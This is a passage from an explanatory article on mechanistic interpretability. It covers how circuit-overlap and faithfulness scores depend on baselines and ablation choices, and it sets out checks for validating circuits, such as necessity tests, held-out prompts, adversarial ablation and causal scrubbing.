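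The overlap also depended on what was compared. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.155. Repeating the search on the same model gave an overlap of about 0.8, but in the sparse model a random baseline of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

Sheng and Fu ranked models trained in different ways by the size of their circuits, and the ranking stayed the same under several extraction methods. Claims about circuit size can therefore be repeatable even when claims about which parts the circuits contain are not. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the kind of circuit, how they extracted it, how they broke ties and what a random baseline would score.

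### Faithfulness scores that change with the test

Researchers often summarise how well a circuit matches its model with a single faithfulness score. On the names task, the usual score divides the circuit's margin between the right and wrong names by the full model's margin. If the full model's margin is 4 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 75%.

The score depends heavily on the details of the test, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

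1. How finely to divide the model.
2. Whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths.
3. Which values to put in their place.
4. Whether to ablate every token or only some.
5. Whether to destroy the signal on a normal prompt or restore it on an altered one.
6. Whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same choices. The researchers who traced the names circuit by hand described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. This test is looser because a node left in place still sends its output along every edge, including those outside the circuit.

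Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. With contrast values, the rest of the model still signals that a name should come next, while with zeros the circuit has to do this itself. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that a score depends on the test as well as the circuit, and ask researchers to state exactly what they are claiming.

A high faithfulness score for a circuit may not predict how well the model works once the parts outside the circuit are deleted. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared ten ways of ranking the components of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. The rankings with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less accuracy when the lowest-ranked 30% of the model was removed (a rank correlation of −0.78). EAP-IG, which had a strong faithfulness score, kept only 57.1% of the original accuracy, while IBCircuit kept 98.6%. The comparison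 used one task and one random seed, so the size of the effect could easily change. Still, it gives a reason not to delete parts of a model just because a circuit diagram leaves them out.

### Seven checks

No single test settles whether a circuit is real, but researchers can combine several, starting with the cheapest.

If a circuit is **necessary**, removing only that circuit should stop the model from doing the task. This test can reveal that the model doesn't use the circuit. The result is more informative if the model keeps its other abilities, since removing almost anything important breaks everything at once. In a sparse model that had learned to combine two proof rules, Sheng and Fu removed the nodes that appeared only in the circuits for combined rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on proofs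 with a single rule stayed above 99%.

A necessity test doesn't reveal whether a circuit is missing parts, and both of the nearly separate circuits for the names task passed it. It can also reject a real circuit, because GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed. In a related test, Drori removed each node from the model in turn and checked whether the 20 whose removal did the most damage were in the circuit. Most weren't, but many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, so they may only keep the model in its normal range and have little to do with the task.

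**Held-out variants.** The circuit should also behave like the full model on prompts that the search didn't use, especially prompts that separate two rules that give the same answers on the original examples. Drori caught the wrong pronoun rule this way. The circuit's answers should be compared with the model's answers, not the correct ones, because a circuit that was correct on every same-gender prompt would also be a poor match for a model that is correct on 81% of them. The weakness of this check is that somebody has to think of the alternative rule before writing prompts to test for it.

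Repeating the search from different starting masks shows whether the result depends on luck. A single run of Drori's search might have found either pronoun rule. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every run can find the same shortcut if the examples allow it. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since two circuits may differ only in interchangeable parts. Testing all the circuits on held-out prompts helps distinguish harmless differences from important ones.

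Running the same search on a nonsense task that the model can't have learned shows how much of a circuit's performance can come from fitting the mask. The test compares the sizes of the nonsense circuit and the real one at the same loss. If both needed 10 nodes, finding the real circuit would be no evidence that the model uses it. A much larger nonsense circuit supports the search in general, but it can't show that any particular circuit is right. The two tasks also need to be closely matched, since a nonsense task with more names or more possible answers would need a larger circuit anyway.

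A researcher can compare each circuit node's activations in the pruned model with those in the full model on the same prompts, and do the same with attention patterns. This requires no new search and detects nodes whose meaning changes after pruning. In Drori's examples, the difference was obvious at a glance. But the check covers only the nodes kept in the circuit, so it would miss the problem in the 2 + 5 − 5 example, where the remaining part contributes 2 both before and after pruning.

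**Random or adversarial ablation.** That example is a reason to remove only some of the parts outside the circuit. If each of the two large parts has an even chance of being removed, the score will be wrong half the time, at −3 or 7. Leaving some of these parts in place should also keep the residual stream closer to its normal size, which makes it harder to exploit layer normalisation.

Random removal can still miss effects that are individually small. Suppose 50 outside parts each add 0.1 to the score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing a random half typically changes the score by about 0.5, but removing the 50 that add to it lowers the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the most damaging set to remove, on the sentence about the princess.

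The adversary needs limits, because with enough freedom it can break even a correct circuit. If it can choose a different set of parts for every prompt, it can combine small random effects that have nothing to do with the task. One way to prevent this is to make it choose one set for a whole batch of prompts. Even then, passing the test shows only that the circuit still works when other parts are removed, not that anyone has described its nodes correctly.

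**Causal scrubbing.** This procedure, which Chan and others proposed in 2022, tests the description as well as the list of parts. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, a circuit has to meet two conditions:

1. If the explanation gives two values of a node the same meaning, swapping one for the other shouldn't affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on ordinary text shouldn't affect performance either.

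If the neuron that records whether a string opened with a double or a single quotation mark records nothing else, replacing its value on one double-quoted string with its value on another should not hurt performance. If performance drops, the exact value must carry other information that the explanation leaves out.

The second condition is stricter than average ablation. Suppose a node outside the circuit has a value of 4 on a tenth of all tokens and 0 on the rest, and a value of 4 disrupts the circuit. Average ablation would always set the node to 0.4, and if that value does no harm, the test would never reveal the problem. Drawing values from ordinary text would reveal it about a tenth of the time.

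Causal scrubbing can require a huge amount of computation in its full form, because it treats every path from the input to the output separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion paths in total. Miller and colleagues left out tests of this kind for that reason. Causal scrubbing also can't detect an error that doesn't affect performance on the chosen prompts, so it needs varied examples as much as the simpler checks do.

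Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits meet the first condition on only some of their tasks, and that in early experiments the second condition was much harder to meet than the average-ablation test.
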